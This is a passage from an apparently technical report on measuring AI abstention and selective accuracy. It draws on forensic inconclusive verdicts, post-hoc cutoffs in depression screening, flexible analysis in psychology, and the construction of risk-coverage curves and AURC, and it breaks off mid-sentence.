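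The distinction also matters when improving a model. More knowledge should reduce abstention on AA-Omniscience, but it can't supply the details missing from a question like "What is the right dose?" Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Ravikumar points out that this average comes from two pairs of models, all from 2025 or earlier, which limits how far it generalizes. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the decline: reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain explicitly when it can't. If so, a confidence score read from inside the model might catch some unanswerable questions that the model doesn't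 flag in its written replies.

Whether a question is answerable can change over time and differ between systems. An unsolved problem becomes answerable when somebody solves it, and a question about current prices is answerable for a model that can search the web. Testers therefore have to record which questions they consider unanswerable, and for which systems, before they grade the replies.

### Inconclusive verdicts in forensic science

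Firearms examiners have argued about abstentions for years, with people's liberty at stake. An examiner compares marks on two fired bullets, or on two cartridge cases, and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns did) or an inconclusive result. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, ran a large test for the FBI in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. After excluding a few unusable replies, these were the verdicts on bullets:

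| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

A false identification, which attributes bullets from different guns to the same gun, could lead to the conviction of an innocent person. There were 20 false identifications among the 2,842 verdicts on bullets from different guns, a rate of 0.7%. If inconclusive verdicts are excluded, 981 verdicts remain and the rate is 2.0%. If inconclusive verdicts are also counted as errors, the rate is 66% (1,881 of 2,842).

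Monson and colleagues reject the last calculation because an inconclusive verdict makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so it can't be false. Bullets often carry too few marks to support a definite verdict, and an examiner who admits this is doing the job properly. They had also made the test hard on purpose, using guns made consecutively and steel-jacketed bullets that take marks poorly. *Blind testing in firearms* compares an inconclusive verdict to the detection limit of a chemical test, but also says that laboratories should investigate when a definite verdict was possible.

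Critics answer that examiners can control their own error rate by choosing when to say "inconclusive". *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that this option creates two thresholds, one for identification and one for elimination, and that examiners call everything between them inconclusive. *A call for open science in forensics* objects that examiners set these thresholds differently, which directly affects the measured accuracy, and that well over 40% of the verdicts in the FBI test were inconclusive. Some of these verdicts resulted from laboratory policy rather than the bullets, because 7% of the examiners worked under policies that forbid eliminations based on fine marks. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports that almost half the responses in a commercial proficiency test were inconclusive, and argues that testers must score every response.

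A similar dispute over a study of handwriting examiners shows how both sides can be right about the arithmetic. Kukucka complained that the study had in effect counted inconclusive verdicts as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted them as neither correct nor incorrect. Kukucka's complaint holds for a false-positive rate calculated over all verdicts, because an inconclusive verdict, like a correct elimination, adds one to the denominator and nothing to the errors. But an inconclusive verdict also lowers the share of correct eliminations, as Hicklin and colleagues say. Reporting both rates resolves the dispute, and Hicklin and colleagues say that their study did this.

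Some researchers propose instead that a panel of experts decide which inconclusive verdicts were justified, by judging whether each pair of bullets carried enough information. But in a trial described by Monson and colleagues, 13 examiners agreed unanimously on only 7 of 20 comparisons. In a study of palm prints, there were 45 cases in which one examiner declared a match against a consensus that there was none, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

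The 66% is the least useful of the three rates, because an honest "I can't tell" counts the same as a false accusation. The 0.7% makes definite verdicts look more trustworthy than they are. The 2.0% comes closest to selective risk, but it means little unless the reader also knows that examiners gave no definite verdict on 65% of the bullets from different guns.

Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, show how much leaving out inconclusive verdicts can raise measured accuracy. Their 228 examiners compared 900 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns. Correct eliminations made up 99% of the definite verdicts but only 64% of all verdicts. Examiners gave inconclusive verdicts on 36% of the pairs from different guns and only 6% of the pairs from the same gun, so an inconclusive verdict was evidence that the guns were different. Guyll and colleagues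 therefore want prosecutors to disclose such verdicts to the defence.

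## Evidence from medicine and psychology on cutoffs chosen after the fact

Many medical tests produce a number, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before a doctor acts on it. Researchers often choose this cutoff using the same patients on whom they report the test's accuracy, just as a developer does when choosing a confidence threshold after the fact. Some research teams have pooled data from many such studies to measure how much this inflates the reported accuracy.

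### Sensitivity, specificity and the Youden index

The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire with nine questions about symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. People who score at or above a cutoff count as positive and should then see a clinician. Sensitivity is the share of people with depression who score at or above the cutoff. Specificity is the share of people without depression who score below it. Raising the cutoff can only lower sensitivity or leave it unchanged, and can only raise specificity or leave it unchanged. The Youden index combines the two:

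Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

It is 0 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. *Detecting Depression in Patients with Coronary Heart Disease* gives the figures for 730 British heart patients:

| PHQ-9 cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93.8% | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| 8 | 93.8% | 83.8% | 0.78 |
| 9 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 84.4% | 89.8% | 0.74 |

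A researcher looking for the "optimal" cutoff would pick 8. Judging from the percentages, only 32 of the 730 patients had a depressive disorder. Of those, 30 scored at least 8 and 28 scored at least 9, so two scored exactly 8. If those two had scored one point higher, the Youden index at 9 would have been 0.80, and the researcher would have picked 9 instead.

Researchers can also choose what "optimal" means. Ghosal (2025), in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, describes three alternatives to the Youden index, one of which maximizes the product of sensitivity and specificity. That rule also gives 8 here, but the rules can give different cutoffs on other data.

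### A population made from 100 studies

The best direct measurement of the bias comes from Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. They treated this pool as the full population, so they knew every cutoff's true accuracy. The cutoff with the highest Youden index was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

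They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes (100, 200, 500 and 1,000 people) and treated every sample as a separate study. In each one they found the cutoff with the highest Youden index and recorded its sensitivity and specificity in that sample. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between the averages and the true values for a cutoff of 8. The third column of differences is the sum of the first two, and the last column gives the result when every sample used a cutoff of 8.

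| Participants | Sensitivity, chosen cutoff | Specificity, chosen cutoff | Youden index, chosen cutoff | Sensitivity, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.6 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

In samples of 100, the "optimal" cutoff ranged from 2 to 21 and was 8 in only 17% of the samples. In samples of 1,000, it ranged from 5 to 11 and was 8 in 33% of them.

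Sensitivity was inflated much more than specificity because few participants were depressed. A sample of 100 contained about ten people with depression, so each of them moved sensitivity by about ten percentage points, while each of the other 90 moved specificity by about one. Luck therefore affected sensitivity more, and often determined which cutoff performed best. Even in samples where a cutoff of 8 was chosen, sensitivity was too high on average, because 8 was more likely to be chosen when it happened to perform well in the sample.

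When every sample used a cutoff of 8, average sensitivity stayed within a point of the true value at all four sample sizes. Individual small samples still varied a lot, because fixing the cutoff removes only the bias.

The table probably understates how far the chosen cutoffs would fall short of their reported performance in future patients. It compares each sample's figures with those of the best cutoff in the population, but most samples picked a different cutoff, whose true Youden index was lower.

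With ten times as many participants, the inflation of the Youden index fell almost sixfold. In the earlier example with random confidence scores, it would have fallen only about threefold. This is probably because the PHQ-9 does separate depressed people from others, so a larger sample reduces the noise and makes a poor cutoff less likely to be chosen.

One limit of the study is that Levis and colleagues combined studies that had used different kinds of diagnostic interview, and they warn against using a cutoff of 8 in clinics, where the standard is 10. However, the bias was similar when they kept only studies with one type of interview. Another limit is that they tested only the Youden index, which is known to be prone to overestimation, so another rule might inflate accuracy by a different amount. Some of the same researchers had earlier run this experiment on another questionnaire, the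 Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, and also found bias. Using data from 13,255 people, they found that sensitivity was 7 percentage points too high in samples of 100 and 1 point too high in samples of 1,000.

### How common the practice is

*'Optimal' cutoff selection in studies of depression screening tool accuracy* (Brehaut, Neupane and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 212 studies of three depression questionnaires. Researchers had looked for an optimal cutoff in 172 of them. These studies had a median of 194 participants, about 20 of them with depression. Those sample sizes are close to the second row of the table, so a typical study of this kind might overstate sensitivity by about five points.

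In 131 of the 172 studies, the researchers arrived at a cutoff other than the standard one, and in 53 of those they recommended using it. Only four studies had a protocol for choosing the cutoff, and none followed it.

Chance is a simpler explanation for an unusual cutoff than the one researchers often give, which is that their patients need a different cutoff. In the resampling experiment, samples from a single population produced cutoffs from 2 to 21. *Depression Screening and Patient Outcomes in Cancer* lists nine studies of another questionnaire, each with 14 to 40 depressed patients, whose "optimal" cutoffs ranged from 5 to 11. Three other studies used standard cutoffs fixed in advance and found sensitivities of 7% to 50%. Three studies of different patients are too few to show that the cutoffs caused these low figures. But a developer who sets separate confidence thresholds for law,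 medicine and history questions should ask whether the topics really differ or the samples were just small.

### Earlier evidence from diagnosis and cancer research

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, measured this bias by simulating studies of a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 84%. In each study, they chose the cutoff with the highest Youden index. With 40 patients, half of them ill, the median estimates of sensitivity and specificity were both about 90%. With 200 patients, they were 86%, but sensitivity was still overestimated by more than five percentage points in 27% of these larger studies.

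They also looked for the bias in published research, using five systematic reviews that included both studies with a prespecified cutoff and studies with a cutoff chosen from the data. The diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among ill people divided by the odds among healthy people, was 1.71 times as high where researchers had chosen the cutoff from the data (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.82). This difference is equivalent to raising both sensitivity and specificity from 84% to about 87%. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways and the interval almost reaches 1.

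Cancer researchers have a related problem with prognostic markers, which are measurements meant to predict how long a patient will live or whether a tumour will return. They often divide patients into those with high and low values of the marker and compare survival. The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the marker were unrelated to survival. By convention, a P-value below 0.05 counts as a finding, so a useless marker should pass 5% of the time.

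*Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994) warned against trying every value of a prognostic marker as a cutpoint and reporting the one with the lowest P-value. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) puts the resulting false-positive rate at around 40%. Ten independent tests of a useless marker at the 5% level would give the same rate, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. A researcher may try far more than ten cutpoints, but the patient groups they define overlap heavily, as do the sets of answers an AI gives at different confidence thresholds.

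It is possible to correct the P-value for the search. If the researcher searched the middle 80% of the marker's values, and *P* is the lowest P-value found, the formula is:

corrected *P* = −1.63 × *P* × (1 + 2.35 × ln *P*)

Altman applied this kind of correction to a study of two markers in breast cancer. The published P-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 became 0.29 and 0.06, so neither marker was still significant at the 0.05 level. The correction adjusts only the P-value, not the difference in survival between the two groups, which is also exaggerated.

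*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* deliberately demonstrates the effect with a gene whose activity showed no relation to survival when analysed without a cutpoint. In one group of 104 brain tumour patients, the best cutpoint made the death rate look 1.8 times higher when the gene was more active, with a P-value of 0.0041 that rose to 0.094 after correction. In another group, the best cutpoint made high activity look protective.

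Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, used random numbers in place of a real marker. They took survival data for 21 cancer patients, generated 100 random variables and searched for the best cutoff on each. Ten percent of the variables appeared to predict survival. They also reviewed 15 studies that tried to predict outcomes from the texture of tumours in scans. Eight of these both chose cutoffs after the fact and tested many features, and none of the results that Chalkidou and colleagues could correct remained significant.

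### Prespecification as a test of quality

Medical reviewers now routinely check whether a study's cutoff was chosen after the fact. QUADAS-2, a tool that Whiting and colleagues published in 2011, helps them judge the risk of bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy. It covers how the researchers selected patients, used the test under study, and established who was ill, and whether all patients went through the same process. In the part about the test, reviewers must answer "If a threshold was used, was it pre-specified?" If the answer is no, they may rate the study at high risk of bias.

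The question has two weaknesses. A study of 40 people and a study of 10,000 get the same "no", although the bias in the larger study is probably tiny, so reviewers have to consider sample size separately. Reviewers also usually have to rely on the researchers' own account of when they chose the cutoff, since few of the depression studies had a protocol that mentioned it.

Cancer journals have a similar guideline for studies of tumour markers. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* recommends that researchers state which decisions they made in advance and which they made afterwards. It also says that many decisions can sensibly be made only after a first look at the data. Similarly, researchers can't know whether 0.6 or 0.95 is a sensible threshold for a new confidence score until they have seen some scores. That justifies looking at some data first, but those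 data needn't be the ones used to report accuracy.

### Flexible analysis in psychology

A cutoff is only one of the choices a researcher can make after seeing results. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each began with 20 participants per group, and the simulated researcher reported success if any permitted analysis gave a P-value below 0.05. With a single analysis fixed in advance, 5% of the experiments would have been reported as successes.

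| What the researcher could choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 participants per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three treatment groups | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

If the four choices had acted separately, the combined rate would have been about 36%. The actual rate was much higher because the researcher could combine the choices, testing each outcome with and without the extra participants for every selection of groups.

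Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which students listened to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. By choosing what to analyse and when to stop collecting data, they obtained a statistically significant result that hearing the Beatles song had made students almost a year and a half younger.

The 60.7% figure applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms and reports whatever works, and the simulation doesn't measure how many researchers do that. AI developers have close equivalents of each choice. They can switch from selective accuracy to hallucination rate, add questions until the figure looks good, adjust for difficulty, or drop a topic. If a developer fixes the confidence threshold in advance but leaves all of these choices open, that prevents only part of the problem.

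### How far the comparison with AI holds

A confidence threshold works like a diagnostic cutoff, with wrong answers in place of disease. Sensitivity is then the share of wrong answers that the system withholds, and specificity is the share of right answers that it gives. Selective risk corresponds to the share of depressed people among those who score below the cutoff.

We can translate the PHQ-9 result into the terms used for AI. In the pooled population, about 76% of people score below 8, and about 2.6% of those people are depressed. If we use the average inflated figures from samples of 100, that 2.6% becomes about 1.8%. The error is less than one percentage point, but it makes the reported risk about a third too low, which would matter to someone deciding whether to let a system answer medical questions without supervision.

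Small counts cause trouble in both depression screening and AI testing. A model that makes ten errors on 1,000 questions gives a tester about as many errors to work with as there were depressed people in the smallest PHQ-9 samples, and better models make even fewer errors.

The Youden index limits how extreme a chosen cutoff can be, because it penalizes cutoffs that give up too much specificity. AI developers who look only for the highest selective accuracy have no such limit, and in this respect they may do worse than the medical researchers.

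Fresh data are usually much easier to get in AI than in medicine. Every participant in a depression study needs a diagnostic interview, so a researcher with 194 participants can't easily recruit another 194 to check the cutoff. A developer can run a model on new questions within hours, and a computer can grade many answers in mathematics or programming, so a threshold chosen after the fact is harder to excuse. But fresh data are harder to get when only a doctor or lawyer can grade the answers. Developers can also try far more scores, prompts and thresholds than a clinical researcher could, because computing is cheap.

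Medicine has an advantage because its tests stay the same. The PHQ-9 has the same nine questions in every study, so researchers could pool 100 studies to check its standard cutoff, and new studies can adopt that cutoff. A model's confidence scores can change with every version, and Kim and Kang's experiments show that even the text before an answer can change them. A threshold of 0.90 that worked well for one version may be too strict or too lax for the next. Developers therefore have to set the threshold again for each version, but they can keep using the same rule to set it.

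A large sample removes inflation due to chance, but the result can still depend on the cutoff. In the PHQ-9 experiment, most of the inflation had gone by 1,000 participants, and AI test sets are often much larger than depression studies. Heavner, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Dichotomization*, used data on 19,340 American adults to compare the odds of high cholesterol above and below a cutoff for body mass index. Depending on the cutoff, the odds were 1.1 to 1.9 times as high in the heavier group. The official cutoffs for overweight and obesity gave 1.7 and 1.2. The confidence intervals were only about 0.1 wide on either side, so chance explains very little of this range. A researcher could pick whichever figure suits their argument without readers noticing. Heavner and colleagues recommend plotting the result for every cutoff, so that readers can look up the one that matters to them.

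## Risk-coverage curves

Heavner and colleagues advise plotting the result for every cutoff, and their advice applies equally to confidence thresholds. For a system that can abstain, this plot is the risk-coverage curve, which Geifman and El-Yaniv describe as the system's entire performance profile.

### Building and reading the curve

To draw the curve, a tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. After each answer, the tester works out the selective risk so far and plots it against coverage. The ten-question example gives these points:

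| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Risk with a perfect ranking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Average risk with a random ranking | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

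The right-hand end of the curve is always the overall error rate, because the system answers everything at full coverage. A perfect ranking puts all the right answers first. If overall accuracy is *a*, its risk is zero up to a coverage of *a*, and 1 − *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. The example's curve meets this ideal from 80% coverage onwards because the two least confident answers are both wrong. A random ranking gives a flat line on average, though any single random ordering varies around it.

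Risk can also rise as coverage falls. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, prove that raising the threshold never raises the true risk if the answers in any range of scores are wrong at least as often as the answers above that range. They tested six systems, each built around a different language model, on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts. All six had a higher error rate at 80% coverage than when they answered everything. The error rate of the system built on Flan-T5 rose from 44% to 46%, so the answers it withheld must have been wrong only about 35% of the time. These figures contradict the paper's statement that risk consistently declines as coverage falls. However, the increases are small and may be partly chance, and the six results are not independent because the systems shared the component that produced the confidence scores.

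### What publishing the curve prevents

A developer who publishes the whole curve cannot hide unflattering thresholds. If the developer claims 100% accuracy for the ten-question system, the curve also shows that its accuracy is 83% when it answers six questions. A hospital that needs half its questions answered can look up the risk at 50% coverage.

But even with the full curve, the developer can still put the 100% in a headline, and a reader can pick out each product's best point when comparing products. Either way, the threshold is chosen after seeing the results, which inflates the figure as usual. The developer can also draw curves for several confidence scores or sets of questions and publish only the best one.

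The curve also does not set a threshold for use. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and check the chosen threshold on new data. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) studied systems that classify images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal. One system made no errors on the 73% of images it was most confident about, but Albzour and Lam warn against treating that point as a clinically validated threshold.

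### An interval for one point and a band for the whole curve

The *k*th answer can move the curve by at most 1/*k*. In the ten-question example, the fourth answer raised it by 25 percentage points. The thousandth answer can move it by at most 0.1 points. The left end of the curve is therefore the least reliable, and it is also where developers find their highest accuracy figures.

Abdaljalil and colleagues give a formula for how far the measured risk can be from the true risk when the threshold is fixed in advance. With *n* answered items, the two differ by more than *ε* with probability at most 2e^(−2*nε*²). At 95% confidence, this allows for an error of up to 19 percentage points with 50 answered items and 1.9 points with 5,000. They give the larger error with few answered items as a reason to evaluate systems at moderate coverage.

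The formula has to work for any error rate, so it is very cautious when errors are rare. An exact calculation gives a tighter limit. Suppose a system takes a test of 1,000 questions, and the 50 answers that clear the threshold are all right. If the true selective risk is *p*, the probability of getting all 50 right is (1 − *p*)^50, which equals 5% when *p* is 5.8%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5.8%, even though the curve shows 0%. If one of the 50 answers had been wrong, the limit would have been 9.1%.

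These limits hold only if the developer fixed the threshold before the test. A developer who calculates a separate 95% limit at each of 100 thresholds should expect up to five of them to be too low, on average. The limit at the threshold with the lowest measured risk is more likely than most to be too low, because favourable luck lowers both the measured risk and the limit. A developer who quotes a point picked from the curve therefore needs a band, which is a set of limits that all hold at once with 95% probability.

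*SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning that language models write out, includes a simple way to get such limits. The developer lists *K* possible thresholds before the test and calculates each limit at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/*K* instead of 0.95. With 100 thresholds, each limit has at most a 0.05% chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most 100 × 0.05%, or 5%. In the example, (1 − *p*)^50 must now equal 0.0005, which gives a limit of 14.1%:

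| Thresholds the developer could pick from | Limit with 50 answers, none wrong | Limit with 500 answers, none wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 11.3% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 14.1% | 1.5% |

This band is wider than it needs to be because the method allows for the worst case, in which the limits at different thresholds fail separately. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers, so their limits tend to fail together. The band also covers only one confidence score. A developer who chose among five scores as well as 100 thresholds would need limits for 500 combinations, which would raise the 14.1% to 16.8%.

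### Tied scores

The construction above assumes that every answer has its own score, but language models that state their confidence tend to repeat a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. A threshold must accept or reject all answers with the same value together. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest, but reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

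In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) found between 1 and 13 distinct levels of stated confidence in 25 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5-nano had a single level on all three datasets, so its curve consists of one point at full coverage.

Ties can also remove the lowest-risk part of a curve. If the ten-question system had stated 90% confidence for each of its five most confident answers, the first point would be at 50% coverage with a risk of 20%, and no one could claim 100% accuracy for it.

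Some software joins the few real points on a risk-coverage curve with straight lines, which pass through combinations of coverage and risk that no threshold produces. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence scores by their average accuracy over the whole curve. A score based on agreement among four samples came first when they used straight lines and last when they used steps. One likely reason is that accuracy is set by convention to 100% when a system answers nothing, so a straight line from there to the first real point adds a stretch of high accuracy that no threshold produces. Breaking ties in confidence by the order of items in a file can be just as misleading, because a file that happens to list the right answers first gives a nearly perfect curve. Testers should mark the points that a threshold can reach and join them with steps.

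A finer score is a better solution to ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each possible digit of the stated confidence by the probability the model gave it, and reached 98% accuracy by rejecting only 28.1% of the answers. Sun and colleagues asked ten sub-questions about each item and combined the replies, which gave up to 282 score levels but made the ranking worse for some strong models. A developer could also answer a random part of a tied group, but then which users get an answer would be random.

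### Comparing two systems

If one system's curve is lower at every coverage, it is the better choice whatever coverage the user needs. But curves can cross, as they did in the PubMedQA test. Averaged over all coverages, the system built on Llama 3.3 had a slightly lower risk than the one built on DeepSeek (43% against 44%). At 80% coverage its risk was higher (62% against 59%), so it must have done better somewhere below 80%. When curves cross, a developer who has seen them can choose a coverage that favors either system. The developer should therefore base the coverage on the intended use and state it before the test.

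Curves are also hard to compare when the systems differ in overall accuracy. Suppose system A is right on 90% of all questions but has random confidence scores, and system B is right on 60% but gives every correct answer a higher confidence score than any wrong one. A's risk is 10% at every coverage. B's risk is zero up to 60% coverage and passes 10% at about 67%. A user who needs half the questions answered should choose B, and one who needs 80% answered should choose A.

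*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) evaluates confidence scores separately from accuracy by measuring how far each curve is from the ideal curve for a system of the same accuracy. The thesis applies this measure to image classifiers trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect individual records and makes the classifiers less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the average distance for a standard confidence score was 0.019 without differential privacy and 0.205 with the strictest privacy setting. Rabanser concludes that differential privacy makes it harder for a system to identify which of its answers are right.

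This adjustment doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. When confidence scores are worthless, the distance from the ideal at 50% coverage is 10 points for a system that is 90% accurate and 40 points for one that is 60% accurate. Lower accuracy may therefore account for part of the increase that Rabanser measured.

### Pooling scores that are not comparable

When data are scarce, testers often use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into five parts and train five models, each on four of the parts, then test each model on the part it hasn't seen. This gives one prediction for every item, but the confidence scores come from five different models. Suppose one model gives its right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98, while another gives 0.90 and 0.80. Each model ranks its own answers perfectly, but in a pooled ranking the first model's wrong answers come before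 the second model's right ones.

Albzour and Lam warn about this in their own study of 917 cell images, in which they rescaled the scores separately for each fold. They compared a single model with an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from two models:

| Average risk over the curve | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five separate curves | 0.45% | 0.22% |
| One pooled curve | 0.72% | 0.20% |

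The single model's average risk was about twice the ensemble's on the separate curves and 3.6 times the ensemble's on the pooled curve. Albzour and Lam base their statistical comparison on the separate curves, which is the safer choice, but their figure of 73% coverage without an error comes from the pooled curve. The same problem can arise when a developer merges results from several model versions or prompts.

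### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot looked for the causes of the gap between a real curve and the ideal one. They define the gap at a given coverage as the ideal accuracy minus the system's selective accuracy. In the ten-question example it is 17 points at 60% coverage and zero at 80%. They argue that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it covers | What can reduce it |
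|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | Errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the answered items | Cleaner labels, if the labels are at fault |
| Limited model | Further errors on those items because the model is not the best possible one | A larger or better model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost because the system answered the wrong items | A confidence score that uses more information |
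| Finite sample | Chance error in the test | More test items |
| Other factors | Incomplete training, unfamiliar data, tied scores, a misplaced threshold | Better training, and data from the place of use |

Noise can make the ideal curve unattainable. If every answer has a 60% chance of being right and nothing distinguishes the items, no score can do better than a random one. The ranking error is then zero, even though the gap from the ideal curve is large.

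Rabanser and Papernot call the sum an error budget, but it is too loose to show how much each cause contributes. The gap cannot exceed the selective risk, because the ideal risk is never negative. As the table describes them, irreducible noise and the limits of the model add up to the whole selective risk even without ranking error.

Their formula for the limited-model term also has a flaw. For yes-or-no questions, it compares the model's chance of being right with the chance that the correct answer is "yes". A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero on this term, however often it is wrong. Suppose "yes" is correct 30% of the time and nothing distinguishes the questions. The gap at 30% coverage is then 70 points. With unlimited data, the noise, model and ranking terms should account for the whole gap, but they add up to only 30 points. The five terms are still a useful list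 of causes to investigate.

The experiments support several items on that list. The gap was smaller for larger networks on two sets of photographs, and it was larger for images whose labels people disagreed about. It also grew when Rabanser and Papernot corrupted the photographs and when they tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system.

They also tested two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The version with 4 billion parameters was right on 59.6% of the questions and had an average gap of 0.107 over all coverages. The version with 12 billion was right on 74.5% and had an average gap of 0.082. The larger model's gap was smaller because it made fewer mistakes, not because it ranked its answers better. With a worthless score, the average gap for accuracy *a* is −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.308 for the smaller model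 and 0.219 for the larger one. The measured gaps were 35% and 37% of those values.

The smaller model's average gap was 0.316 on the noisiest quarter of the questions and 0.018 on the easiest quarter. But Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the "noisy" quarter probably includes many questions that are hard but have clear answers.

### Why rescaling confidence does not repair the ranking

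Developers often correct overconfident scores by rescaling them, but rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can't change the curve. Squaring every score in the ten-question example turns the top three, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.90, into about 0.94, 0.88 and 0.81. A threshold of 0.81 now selects the same three answers that 0.90 did. The new scores may match observed accuracy better, but at every coverage the system answers the same items and gets the same ones wrong. As Sun and colleagues point out, this kind of rescaling also can't separate tied scores. Rescaling that sorts scores into a few bins is worse because it creates new ties.

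The most widely used method, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. It divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. With two possible answers, this doesn't change how items rank by their top probability, but with three or more it occasionally does. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, item A has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and item B has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, A has the higher top probability (0.576 against 0.512), but at a temperature of 3, B does (0.428 against 0.411). They argue that such swaps are too rare to help much.

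Their experiments with photographs in 100 classes support this. Temperature scaling improved calibration in networks of three sizes but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging changes how the answers are ranked. They saw the same pattern with the smaller Gemma 3 model and an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies. Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. Albzour and Lam's ensemble had about half the single model's average risk on the separate curves, but its probabilities matched the observed accuracy less closely.

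## Area summaries of the curve

A benchmark that tests 13 confidence scores on 6 datasets produces 78 risk-coverage curves, many of which will cross. Researchers usually reduce each curve to one number, most often the area under it. The area doesn't depend on any single threshold, so nobody can improve it by picking a threshold after seeing the results.

Traub and colleagues give a second reason for summarizing the curve in one number. Someone who develops a confidence score doesn't know at what coverage other people will use it, and comparing scores at only one coverage can mislead the developer about how well the score works in general.

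### Five measures

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all coverages. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed it at a time when researchers had no agreed way to evaluate confidence scores. If *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* most confident of *N* answers, then

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *N*, with the sum running up to *k* = *N*

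A lower AURC is better. AURC depends on both the accuracy of the answers and how well the confidence score ranks them, so you can tell little about either from the AURC alone. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* that an AURC of 0.05 can come from a perfect score or a useless one. A useless score gets 0.05 on average if the system is 95% accurate, and a perfect score gets about 0.05 if the system is 70% accurate.

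Excess AURC is meant to solve this. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv subtract the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. For an overall error rate *r*, that ideal value is approximately

ideal AURC = *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*)

Excess AURC is the same quantity as the average gap that Rabanser and Papernot measured, so it still depends on accuracy. Even a useless confidence score has a small excess AURC if the system is accurate enough.

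Cattelan and Silva therefore divide the excess by the excess of a useless score:

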